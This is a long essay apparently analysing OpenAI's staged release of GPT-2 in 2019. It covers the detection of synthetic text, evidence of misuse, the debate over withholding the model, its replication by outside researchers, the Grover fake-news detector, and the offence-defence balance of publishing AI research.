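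OpenAI's own detector did better under easier conditions. OpenAI built it by training RoBERTa, an existing language model with up to 355 million weights, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. It detected about 95% of the synthetic text. OpenAI did not think this was good enough to rely on alone, and a calculation shows why. If a website receives 100,000 posts a day and 1,000 of them are synthetic, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds will catch 950 synthetic posts but also flag 4,950 human ones, so about five out of six flags will be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 999 synthetic posts and wrongly flag only 99 human ones. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

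Text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to detect. Accuracy also depended heavily on the method used to pick words from the model's predictions. A detector trained on text from one method could do worse on text from another, and fine-tuning the model lowered accuracy further. An adversary can deliberately switch methods and fine-tune the model. OpenAI helped researchers improve on its detector by publishing it, but admitted that this also let people who wanted to evade detection test their text first.

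After nine months, there was still no reliable defence against synthetic text. OpenAI had hoped in May that detection research would give it "the confidence to publish larger models", but in November it published the largest one while calling detection a long-term challenge. It had never made a working detector a condition of release, but the delay was supposed to give defenders a lead in detection, and it gave them little.

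The work on bias was even less complete. OpenAI tested GPT-2 for some biases concerning gender, race and religion, and used the results to write a model card, a document that warns users about a model's weaknesses. It said that its tests were not comprehensive and that the field still lacked standards for studying bias. The post on the final release gives no results from Oregon's bias tests or from the Texas work on detection. Staged release also works less well against bias than against deliberate misuse. A well-meaning company can do harm by using a biased model to answer customers, and watching for criminals would not reveal that harm.

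### What "no strong evidence of misuse" could show

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had found no malicious code, instructions for misuse or actual cases.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring public online forums, including ones where people organise disinformation and abuse. Talk of misusing the model had declined by the middle of May, and the participants seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this talk largely to the press coverage in February. They distinguished these people from moderately skilled programmers who might build a spam tool to sell, and from well-funded groups, such as those that work for governments. The activities of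 well-funded groups are very hard to observe, which limits what monitoring public forums could show.

Suppose someone initially put the chance of misuse at 50%. If a search would detect any misuse 90% of the time, finding none lowers that chance to about 9%. If it would detect misuse only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%. OpenAI's monitoring was probably closer to the first case for amateurs who boast on public forums, and closer to the second, or worse, for an intelligence agency. Finding no misuse is therefore decent evidence that the smaller versions did not set off the wave of crude, open abuse that some of the February headlines might have led people to expect, but it is very weak evidence about skilled, discreet users. The detection results make this problem worse, because people are less likely to notice and report synthetic text the more convincing it is.

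The period was also short, and for most of it the public had only the smaller models. When OpenAI reported its finding, the 774-million version had been public for less than three months and the full version was only just coming out. Vanya Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan had publicly released their own full-sized copy in August, also less than three months earlier. OpenAI therefore inferred the full model's safety largely from how people had behaved with the smaller models and from the small difference in credibility scores. It acknowledged part of this uncertainty, writing that it could not be aware of all threats and that determined people could build such models without its help.

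The finding also could not show whether the delay had done any good. Until the full-sized copy appeared in August, the forums would have looked much the same whether GPT-2 was harmless at every size or the full version was dangerous and OpenAI had kept it from people who would have misused it. To learn which was true, someone would have had to release a comparable model in February and watch what happened.

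## The case for and against withholding GPT-2

Nobody made that comparison in February 2019, so people judged OpenAI's decision on a technical paper, a small model and some sample texts. They often confused the question of whether the full GPT-2 was dangerous with the question of whether it was a good occasion for AI researchers to start withholding some of their work. Several of OpenAI's defenders answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

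OpenAI helped cause the confusion. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator?*, OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, and about half of the message covered GPT-2 while the other half covered the ethics of releasing models in general. OpenAI's representatives later said they had been worried mainly about text generators as a class, which few people who saw only the headlines could have known.

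### How dangerous the model was

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made the fullest case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He wrote that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. In the best-known one, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 named the animals after their horn and then gave them four horns. Zhang thought the absurd subject also made the model look better, because nonsense is less out of place in a story about talking unicorns. He later corrected his essay because he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. The right ones were much closer in quality to the stories OpenAI had picked.

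Researchers also disagreed about how large an advance GPT-2 was. They measured this by perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. One critic joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the record on a set of Wikipedia articles by 0.8, "So it's dangerous now". Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who answered Zhang in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, preferred a test called LAMBADA, in which a reader needs the whole passage to guess the missing word. GPT-2 scored 8.6 on that test, compared with a previous best of 99 and a human score of 1 to 2. LAMBADA better indicates whether a model can keep a long text coherent, which matters for fake articles, but neither test measures harm.

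Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University, was more impressed by the unicorn story than Zhang. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, he recalled searching the output of his own dialogue system in late 2016 for a single sentence that made sense in context. The language researcher Sebastian Ruder wrote in *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order* that the samples were extremely coherent "if you're not concentrating". Many people don't concentrate on what they read online, so that caveat is not very reassuring. Zelikman thought fake news had never needed to be consistent, as long as it roughly repeated its headline.

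In a blog post on Zeus News, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton accepted that realistic machine-written text carried some risk. He had thought so since 2015, when he trained a network to write fake product reviews in the style of a particular reviewer. But he considered GPT-2 an ordinary step that any of tens of laboratories might have taken within a month or two, so he could not see what OpenAI achieved by withholding it.

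Toby Shevlane, who interviewed 42 members of the AI research community for his Oxford thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, called this the identification problem. A laboratory that withholds a model for safety has to point to an ability that is both risky and not yet widely available. But AI usually advances in small steps across many papers, Shevlane explained, so critics can nearly always answer that the latest model is only slightly better than the last. Lipton's objection was fair in the case of GPT-2, but it would apply equally to a far more dangerous model if the field had reached that model gradually.

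### Fake text and doctored photographs

Zhang's main argument applied even if GPT-2 was powerful. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Society has to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about them does not protect anybody from fallout. A deceptive technology, however, loses most of its power once people know about it. Stalin could erase executed enemies from photographs because few people then knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let high-school students alter photographs, with little harm to society. Zhang concluded that the best defence against fake text was to publicise the abilities of text generators as widely as possible.

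Zelikman replied that people use photographs mostly to support what they write and say, whereas they use language to communicate nearly everything. He worried most about astroturfing, or making a view look more popular than it is. Fake comments to the American communications regulator in favour of ending net neutrality had been detected because they followed almost the same format. A model like GPT-2 could make each comment different with very little effort.

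Knowing that fakes exist helps people much less against faked public support than against faked photographs. Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 genuine comments, 70% of them against a proposal, and somebody adds 10,000 machine-written comments in favour. Support appears to rise from 30% to 65%. An official who knows that half the comments are fake still cannot work out the true figure without knowing which half. People can ignore a photograph they distrust, but an official who ignores all the comments also ignores the 10,000 genuine ones.

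Zelikman considered how people might adapt, and disliked every option. Websites could verify each user's identity, but only about 0.1% of Twitter accounts were verified, and people could sell verified accounts. Readers could listen only to people they trusted, but this would formalise echo chambers and would not work on a large forum. People could write longer posts, which were harder to fake, but this would help only until the models improved. These are good reasons to fear easily produced fake text, but weaker reasons to withhold GPT-2, because Zelikman expected somebody to put an equivalent online within a few months.

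Zhang's argument also does not clearly require releasing the full model. If people only need to know what text generators can do, many had already learned that from OpenAI's announcement. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop the methods behind such models and had been warning about misuse for some time. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote that the wider community paid attention only when OpenAI showed what was possible. But he agreed with Zhang that people need to use such tools themselves to understand their limits.

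### Buying time

Howard compared AI with computer security, as Brundage and colleagues had in 2018. In computer security, a zero-day is an attack through a software flaw that nobody has had time to prepare for. Howard was reluctant to make zero-day threats acceptable in AI, and he thought withholding the model would give people at least a couple of months to prepare.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, rejected the comparison with reporting software flaws, partly because no company could repair the public's vulnerability to fake text. Researchers who report software flaws also intend to publish eventually, but in February OpenAI had given no date. EFF expected that delaying release would increase the risk, because powerful institutions would copy the model while the public still did not understand it.

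Zhang accepted that a short delay might be sensible for a particularly dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one. Zelikman would have supported a fixed delay if he had thought lawmakers and researchers would respond in that time, but he did not think they would. OpenAI released the full model within nine months, so the outcome was close to Zhang's fallback position. Announcing a release date in February would have answered one of EFF's objections with little downside, although it would have made it harder for OpenAI to react to evidence of misuse.

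Howard ended his post undecided, because he thought releasing the model would bring misuse sooner and withholding it would weaken defences against misuse. A few days later he told Axios that OpenAI "did the right thing here" but had communicated badly (*Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, 2019).

### Who could check the model, and who could use it

Publishing a model lets others confirm that it performs as its makers report. Zhang trusted OpenAI's results but pointed out that it had earned this trust with earlier work that outsiders could examine. If the field came to accept results without models, less honest laboratories could take advantage. Lowe thought OpenAI had met the usual standard for language papers. It had published hundreds of unselected samples and reported how many attempts each selected one had taken. It had also checked for copying and found that GPT-2's text overlapped with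 the training data less than ordinary human text did. This was more than many papers offered, but outsiders still could not test the full model's performance themselves.

They had even less information about the risks. EFF complained that OpenAI had published a list of bullet points instead of a rigorous risk assessment, and that independent researchers could not study those risks without the model. A doctoral student at Berkeley agreed that outside testing makes a model's abilities clearer, but told Shevlane that by the time open testing shows that people can misuse a model, "it's too late".

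Howard estimated the cost of training a copy of GPT-2. The earlier GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times as large, so it would need 80 processors for a month. A server with eight processors rented for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month. Ten servers would therefore cost around $50,000, and perhaps twice that with trial and error. A government trying to influence a foreign election could easily afford this, while a small research group often could not. Withholding the model was therefore least effective against such governments, which were Howard's main worry.

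Academic researchers resented OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model even more because a few journalists had tried it before the announcement. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, wrote on Twitter that no researchers he knew of had seen it. EFF pointed to the wave of research that followed Google's release of BERT, and asked OpenAI to give academics full access. Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University, told Axios that the decision felt like a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without making anyone safer in the long term.

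Later in 2019, OpenAI's partnership programme met only part of this demand. Researchers at the University of Washington wanted to study how to detect machine-written news. OpenAI offered them a demonstration of the second- or third-largest version, without the weights or any way to change how the program picked words. It picked only from the most likely words, perhaps the top hundred, so its text was predictable and easy for a detector to recognise. The researchers needed to test the less predictable method a competent propagandist would use, so they built their own model instead.

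OpenAI's defenders and critics nearly agreed on this point. Zelikman also wanted non-profit institutions to have the model, under contract and for defined research. According to Shevlane, the obstacle was that OpenAI did not trust academic laboratories to keep a copy from spreading. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI avoided this problem by keeping the model under its control and letting people send it requests. This allowed many experiments, but not those that need the model's weights.

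### The publicity charge

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused it of clickbait. Yann LeCun of Facebook jokingly asked whether people should stop having babies, since any new human might spread fake news. Lipton noted that the big news stories had coincided with the announcement, and said OpenAI had a history of promoting immature work by stressing safety.

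Lowe took the charge seriously. OpenAI had clearly sought coverage, and publicity probably helped a non-profit to raise money. He could not rule out publicity as its main motive, but he found its concern believable because he had been an intern there in 2017 and knew many of the people involved. Knowing them was weak evidence about their motives. He was more persuasive when he argued that the field would have to answer OpenAI's question whatever its reasons for asking.

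Shevlane's interviews are better evidence, although the participants were describing their own conduct afterwards. A senior member of OpenAI told him colleagues who tried GPT-2 in 2018 were worried, and some advised against releasing it before the American elections that November. He also said OpenAI wanted to take a symbolic stance. In January 2019, Google researchers had described writing realistic long articles as an exciting use for a similar model, and OpenAI's staff wanted to frame the subject before others did. They were therefore seeking attention, at least partly for an argument about publishing.

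Shevlane also explained why critics so readily took OpenAI's warning as a boast. A laboratory that warns of its model's dangerous new ability also takes credit for that ability, and academics already felt that industrial laboratories got too much credit. The announcement would have looked much the same whether OpenAI was sincere, self-interested or both.

Releasing a model does not prove good motives either. In October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board proposing to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding (email from the evidence in Musk's lawsuit, quoted in Willison, 2026).

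### Practising on a weak model

OpenAI's defenders relied most on the argument that researchers should learn caution before they urgently need it. The senior OpenAI member told Shevlane that publication habits had to start changing "when it will seem like a big joke", or the field would not be ready five years later. Dario Amodei cited social media as a warning. He said its designers had not considered that they might be changing public debate, and that society was now suffering as a result. Zelikman called GPT-2 a "good toy example", with consequences real enough to make people think but too limited for a mistake to be a disaster.

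Zhang and EFF feared that withholding GPT-2 would set a harmful precedent. OpenAI was influential, and if it made secrecy respectable, companies with commercial reasons to hide their work could follow its example. Another objection was that false alarms reduce trust. One researcher, whom Shevlane quotes, warned in 2020 that people would stop listening if every breakthrough revived talk of human-level AI. This is a problem for withholding any model as practice. Little is lost by withholding a harmless model, but the more harmless it looks, the more people conclude that the caution was silly.

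Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that many machine-learning researchers were critical of the decision to withhold GPT-2, while people in AI policy were largely positive about it, even though they did not think the model especially risky. The table compares some of the participants' answers to the two questions.

| Who | Was GPT-2 itself dangerous? | Was OpenAI right to withhold it? |
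|---|---|---|
| Anandkumar | No, the risks were still far off | No, it was too early to withhold any research |
| Zhang | Not at its current quality | No, but it was right to raise the question |
| Lipton | No more than similar work | No, it achieved nothing |
| Lowe | Hard to say | Unsure, but the field needed the discussion |
| CSET | Not especially, in the view of policy circles | The discussion was a step in the right direction |
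| Zelikman | Somewhat | Yes, partly as practice |
| Howard | Yes, as a tool for disinformation | Undecided at first, then yes |

Apart from Zelikman and Howard, few of these people thought the model itself posed much danger. They disagreed mainly about whether a weak model was a good one to withhold first.

The dispute also had little to do with the control problem, which had dominated earlier writing on AI safety. Ian Goodfellow, a prominent AI researcher, had argued in 2016 that malicious use by people was the most important safety issue, and that discussions centred on a superintelligence with the wrong goals were too narrow. The concern about GPT-2 fit his view of safety better than Bostrom's. Jack Clark, who had defended the decision as OpenAI's policy director, was more doubtful about its timing five years later. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing it with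 financial trading, where people can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

### Whether preventing misuse was the researchers' job

Some researchers objected to the idea that scientists should limit harm by withholding their work. A senior researcher at an industrial laboratory told Shevlane that he could not imagine a model that was bad for the world on balance, because knowledge is beneficial. A professor remarked that somebody can be stabbed in the eye even with a pen, and that society decides what a technology does. Others thought misuse was a matter for governments, which have the power to stop it.

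Shevlane answered that a trained model is a tool as well as a piece of knowledge. Its makers usually cannot explain what its weights do, but anyone who has the weights can use the model. Publishing it may therefore add little to human understanding while giving many people a new capability.

Researchers at the software company Salesforce made the objection more carefully, arguing that a model's makers should not be the main target of governance because users adapt models in ways the makers do not control. They estimated that GPT-2 had cost $250,000 to train, whereas adapting BERT to a question-answering test cost about $3. A member of OpenAI's policy team drew the opposite conclusion from a similar gap in cost. If few people can afford to train a model and almost anyone can afford to adapt it, the maker has real influence until it publishes the weights and almost none afterwards.

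OpenAI was right about where the control lies, but the Salesforce researchers were right that makers cannot foresee every use. OpenAI later released CLIP, a model for recognising images, in stages. Its staff had worried about surveillance but had given little thought to people using CLIP to steer image generators, which became a popular use.

### What institutions did next

In early March 2019 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and charities, held a dinner with OpenAI to try out a review process. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley write in *When is it appropriate to publish high-stakes AI research?* that the guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company. Lowe had suggested a workshop and a safety checklist the month before, and the Partnership later wrote a list of questions for researchers. In one, researchers were to imagine regretting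 a publication a year later and explain what had gone wrong.

Some companies followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot and described how people could misuse it. AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-weight version of its text generator, because models of that size were already public. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) gives these examples. A grant to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, supported the article.

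Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, wanted researchers to consider more than deliberate misuse, including accidents, how permanent the harm would be, whether its victims could trace it, and what society would lose if the work stayed secret. She accepted that a company might use safety as a pretext. Her remedy drew on Bostrom's distinction between kinds of openness. A company that withholds its code can still publish what its system does and why it is withholding the code, so that others can criticise a poor excuse. This would work best against crude pretexts, as would the public explanations that Brundage and colleagues had wanted. She left open whether the researchers, their employer, an independent board or a government should decide.

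CSET judged that the field had not agreed on firm norms by the end of 2019. A Salesforce release that year showed how easily a review could become a formality. Before publishing CTRL, a large language model, Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, and wrote that the Partnership's experts drew on values "from across society". Shevlane found that Salesforce had dealt only with the Partnership's own staff, who had signed confidentiality agreements, and not with the member organisations. The staff gave Salesforce their list of questions but made no recommendation about release. Salesforce answered the questions privately and published the model. When Shevlane asked to see the answers, he learned they were confidential.

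## Replication, and whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders

In 2019, researchers built several models to match or exceed the full GPT-2, including Salesforce's CTRL. These projects test what a laboratory gains by withholding a model's weights after publishing the method. The laboratory gains almost nothing if outsiders can rebuild the model within weeks. If they need years, other people have time to prepare, provided there is something useful they can do.

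### Connor Leahy's copy

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would release it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, his technical account, that he had never worked with this type of network or with TPUs, Google's processors for training neural networks. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google gave him the rest of the computing power through a free programme for researchers, and he told Shevlane that it was worth about $43,000.

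Leahy had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of corporate greed. He also thought that such a model might help people deal better with misinformation. The secrecy itself attracted him, since "you make something off limits, you make it more enticing". This is close to Bostrom's warning that clumsy secrecy can backfire.

Jack Clark and two of GPT-2's developers talked to Leahy for an hour. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, with examples from Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. This weakened Leahy's confidence, but he still intended to release the model. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, who told him that releasing it would do little direct harm. Shlegeris was concerned about the precedent, because he wanted researchers to be able to take their time over a system that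 worried them. Leahy did not want to become the famous case of somebody who had made that harder.

*the hacker learns to trust*, a LessWrong post about the episode, praised Leahy for avoiding the unilateralist's curse by asking for counter-arguments before he acted. But this worked only because he had announced his plan. Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy otherwise. If someone uploads a model without warning, nobody can talk to them first.

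Leahy's copy was also weaker than he had thought. In *Addendum*, he reported that it scored 109 on the LAMBADA test, where lower is better, compared with GPT-2's 8.6. He thought it probably wrote worse than the small version of GPT-2 that anyone could already download, even though he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. He blamed differences in his training setup, parts of which he had to guess because OpenAI had withheld its training code. Rowan Zellers, who led a similar project at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that Leahy would probably have succeeded with more data, more money and another month. Withholding the code therefore delayed a capable beginner, but probably not for long.

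Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, the group that released the open-weight model GPT-J, according to *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts*. He warned about the control problem in Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, describing a robot that fights anyone who tries to switch it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. By December 2025 he was discussing the dangers of AI in interviews as the founder of ControlAI, according to ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of connor leahy*. In 2019 he had held back mainly out of respect for another laboratory's request for time, and he had never been convinced that GPT-2 itself was very dangerous, so helping to found a group that releases open models was not a sharp reversal.

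### The Brown University copy

On 22 August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published the weights of their own full-sized copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reports that the two had no experience with language models. They adapted the code that Zellers's team had published and rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit. Their copy's perplexity scores were generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2's but better than the next largest version's.

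Gokaslan and Cohen put the cost of training at about $50,000, which covers a single successful run. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google to train ten models, and the first was the best. They removed the larger figure from their post after a reader mocked the idea that anyone with a spare $500,000 could do the same. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could train such a model for under $10,000 in a little over a month. That is plausible for somebody who already knows which settings work, but a beginner might also have to pay for failed runs.

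According to Gokaslan, Google helped because it wanted papers based on large models that were easiest to train on its TPUs, since companies that built on those papers would rent the same hardware. Google's team asked the students to release their model quietly, to avoid headlines about giving away dangerous computing power. To keep GPT-2 private, OpenAI therefore needed hardware suppliers, as well as other laboratories, to show restraint.

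Other groups did show a good deal of restraint. Two days before the Brown release, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with "more than five groups who have replicated GPT-2", none of which had published a full-sized copy. NVIDIA published the code for training a much larger model but kept the weights. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard kept a model of nearly GPT-2's size private, and Microsoft later did the same with a model more than ten times as large. A member of OpenAI told Shevlane that NVIDIA had wanted to avoid bad publicity. The press coverage that annoyed many academics may therefore have helped the delay work.

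If six groups each have a copy and an independent 10% chance of publishing it in any month, the chance that all six hold back for six months is about 2%, compared with 53% for a single group. GPT-2 stayed private for just over six months, which suggests that most groups with a copy were much less inclined to publish than this, although some probably finished their copies late in the period.

Shevlane called the staged release a partial success. He estimated that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could download a model similar to the full GPT-2. Salesforce released CTRL in September, and Zellers's team made its largest model public the same month. In November OpenAI explained its final release as the completion of a test case, but a staff member admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

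### How long withholding can last

Andrej Karpathy, the former OpenAI researcher who had warned Musk about helping Google for free, later tried to match GPT-2 as cheaply as possible. His project, nanochat, is public, and others have improved it. Willison (2025) reported that it could slightly outperform GPT-2 after 12 hours on a rented eight-processor machine, at about $24 an hour. Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy's estimates of the original cost and the cost that January. The newest entry comes from RepoPilot, which summarises software projects automatically, and its cost assumes the same hourly rate.

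| Date | Training time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, OpenAI's original | 168 hours on 32 TPUs | $43,000 |
| October 2025 | 12 hours on eight newer processors | $290 |
| January 2026 | 3.04 hours on eight newer processors | $73 |
| March 2026 | 1.65 hours on eight newer processors | $40 |

The cost of training a model to match GPT-2 fell about a thousandfold in seven years. Karpathy calculated that by January 2026 it had been falling roughly 2.5-fold a year. Some of the latest gains came from AI, and METR (2026) lists automated research on Karpathy's nanochat project among examples of AI agents speeding up AI development. Since January, the comparison with GPT-2 has used an average score across 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, so it does not establish that the cheap models write equally convincing fake news.

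If the cost of reproducing a model falls 2.5-fold a year, somebody with $1 million would have to wait about five years to reproduce a model that costs $100 million today, and somebody with $10,000 about ten. A competitor that can already spend $100 million would not have to wait for the price to fall. Withholding the weights of an expensive model can therefore delay people with little money for years, but a rival laboratory perhaps only for months. These figures are rough, because the cost of a leading model may fall at a different rate. The laboratory withholding the weights has little control over that rate, which depends on better hardware and on the data and training methods that others publish.

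### Grover and the case for releasing generators

Zellers's team published Grover, a model designed to write fake news, in late May 2019 so that researchers could study the threat and learn to detect it. A user gives Grover a headline, a website's name and a date, and it writes a matching article. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights, like GPT-2, and cost about $35,000 to make, including $10,000 to collect the data. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that people rated the trustworthiness of articles from propaganda websites at 2.19 on average, on a scale from 1 to 3, and Grover's rewritten versions at 2.42.

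"Defending Against Neural Fake News" argued that the language model Grover was itself the best defence against the fake articles it generated. To test this, the researchers trained several language models to distinguish Grover's articles from human ones. Each trained on 5,000 articles of each kind, then classified 8,000 new articles one at a time. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Detector | Its weights | Accuracy against the largest Grover | Accuracy against the medium Grover |
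|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 77.2% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% | 78.9% |

Zellers and colleagues reported 92% accuracy for Grover as a detector, against 73% for the best existing detectors. This comparison overstates Grover's advantage, because its best detector was more than four times as large as any competitor. Among detectors of about the same size, Grover still led GPT-2 by nine points. But much of the reported gap came from size, and a defender can build a large detector without releasing a generator.

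Zellers and colleagues traced Grover's remaining advantage to the way it picks words. To avoid nonsense, the program excludes the least likely words, for example those with a combined probability of 4%. If human writers use such words 4% of the time, a human passage of 100 words has only about a 2% chance (0.96^100) of containing none of them, while a machine-written passage never contains any. A copy of the generator is the best detector of this absence because it can calculate which words the generator rated unlikely. Letting the program use every word still leaves its text detectable, because the text then drifts further from normal writing as it gets longer.

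In the main test, the detector and the generator were two stages of the same training run, but a real defender would rarely have a model so similar to the attacker's. When Zellers and colleagues trained the detector on only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover and added articles from the medium version, accuracy was around 78%. With the same few articles alone, it was around 50%, no better than guessing. Having a similar model therefore helped a great deal, but not enough for a reliable defence. Grover did better on news written by the full GPT-2, which it recognised with 96% accuracy.

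Detectors that worked on news also did not necessarily work on other kinds of text. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) cites a finding by Adelani and colleagues that neither Grover nor GPT-2 could accurately detect fake product reviews. Even 96% is far below the 99.9% that OpenAI thought a working system would need.

Zellers and colleagues concluded that releasing generators was critical, since defenders would otherwise have little protection against attackers who built their own. Their evidence better supports giving access to defenders than giving it to everyone. They seem to have partly accepted this, since in May they published the detectors in all sizes but gave the largest generator only to researchers who asked by email. Zellers checked applicants mainly by searching for their names online, which would not have stopped a determined impostor.

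Publishing a detector can also help attackers. They can generate many articles, run them through the detector and use only those that pass. Zellers's team tried this and found that the selected articles were harder to detect, unless the detector had trained on many similar ones. Shevlane also suggested that somebody might be able to recover the generator from the published detector, since the detector is adapted from it.

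### Why software is easier to repair than people

People on both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed from computer security. OpenAI took the term "responsible disclosure" from it, and Howard took the idea of a zero-day threat. Gokaslan objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI waited much longer. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released CTRL, he said that such models were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them, as in security research.

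Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when this reasoning holds. A disclosure's offence–defence balance describes whether it helps attackers, who would do harm, more than defenders, who would prevent it. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth, so a disclosure that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth making.

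A disclosure helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another, if they cannot understand it, or if they lack the equipment to use it. It most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but not discover it. Who is in this zone depends on which part of a model is disclosed. A new idea helps experts who had nearly found it, code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who cannot afford the training.

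How much disclosure helps defenders depends, as it does for attackers, on whether they already had the knowledge and can use it. It also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to spread. Instructions for enriching uranium give defenders very little, because knowing how to build a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

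Shevlane and Dafoe excluded one popular argument, that publishing does little harm because another research group will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. This is good advice for choosing a common rule, since otherwise every group can excuse itself by pointing to the others. But a laboratory acting alone still needs to know whether the others will follow. OpenAI's delay would have been much shorter if NVIDIA and the other groups had published.

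Disclosing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can often fix the flaw completely within weeks, and millions of computers install the fix automatically. Attackers might also have found the flaw without help, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Much AI misuse, by contrast, exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone to obtain money. The victims trusted a familiar voice, which is nearly always sensible, and no update can remove that habit without making ordinary life harder. Security professionals at Elastic make a similar point in *Why we release our security research*, which defends publication in general but describes attacks with generated text, images and sound as "attacks on human perception" that nobody can patch.

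Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more to increase misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than in computer security. They did not measure that fraction. Their factors can still help compare GPT-2 with a tool closer to the software case, such as an AI that finds flaws in programs.

| Question | GPT-2's weights in 2019 | An AI that finds software flaws |
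|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the ability anyway? | Governments would, most amateurs would not | Experts already find flaws, but more slowly |
| Could they use it? | Yes, with modest programming skill | Yes, if they can turn a flaw into an attack |
| Does it help defenders directly? | It helps them build imperfect detectors | It finds the flaws they need to repair |
| Is there a complete solution? | No | Usually, for each flaw |
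| Can the solution spread cheaply? | No, people have to change how they judge text | Often, through automatic updates |

The people who gained most from GPT-2's weights were probably programmers who wanted to sell a spam tool but could not spend $10,000 or more on training. Governments did not need the weights. Neither did large technology companies, which would do much of the defending, because they employed people who could build such models. Publishing the full model therefore helped small-scale attackers and university researchers most. By 2026 almost anyone who could use the weights could also afford to train a similar model, so withholding them would have had little effect on either group.

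Temporary withholding is more useful for the flaw-finding tool than for GPT-2. If the tool can find 100 flaws in a popular program, and the program's makers receive it a month early and repair 90, attackers who download it later will find only ten. A laboratory therefore has a good reason to give defenders early access and publish later. A month's head start on GPT-2 does not make readers that much harder to fool, so the delay mostly postponed any harm.

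However, the early access must last long enough for the repairs. An attacker may need only one of the ten remaining flaws, and some equipment never receives updates. Shevlane and Dafoe described a similar problem with door locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and owners could fully protect themselves only by replacing the whole system. A tool that finds flaws in old hospital equipment could leave hospitals in a similar position. Shevlane and Dafoe's favourable view of disclosure concerned single flaws that the maker has had time to repair. An AI that finds flaws faster than programmers can repair them would help attackers for as long as the backlog lasts.

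## Which early arguments returned in the open-weights debate

In 2019 OpenAI withheld mainly the weights of the full GPT-2, and since 2023 the debate about openness has mostly been about weights. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a language model that anybody could download, while OpenAI and Anthropic let people use their best models only through their own services. Several arguments from 2015 to 2019 then returned. Some reached the later debate through citations or through people who took part in both debates. Others are merely similar, and later writers worried about the same kind of tool may well have thought of them independently.

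### How staged release became part of a scale

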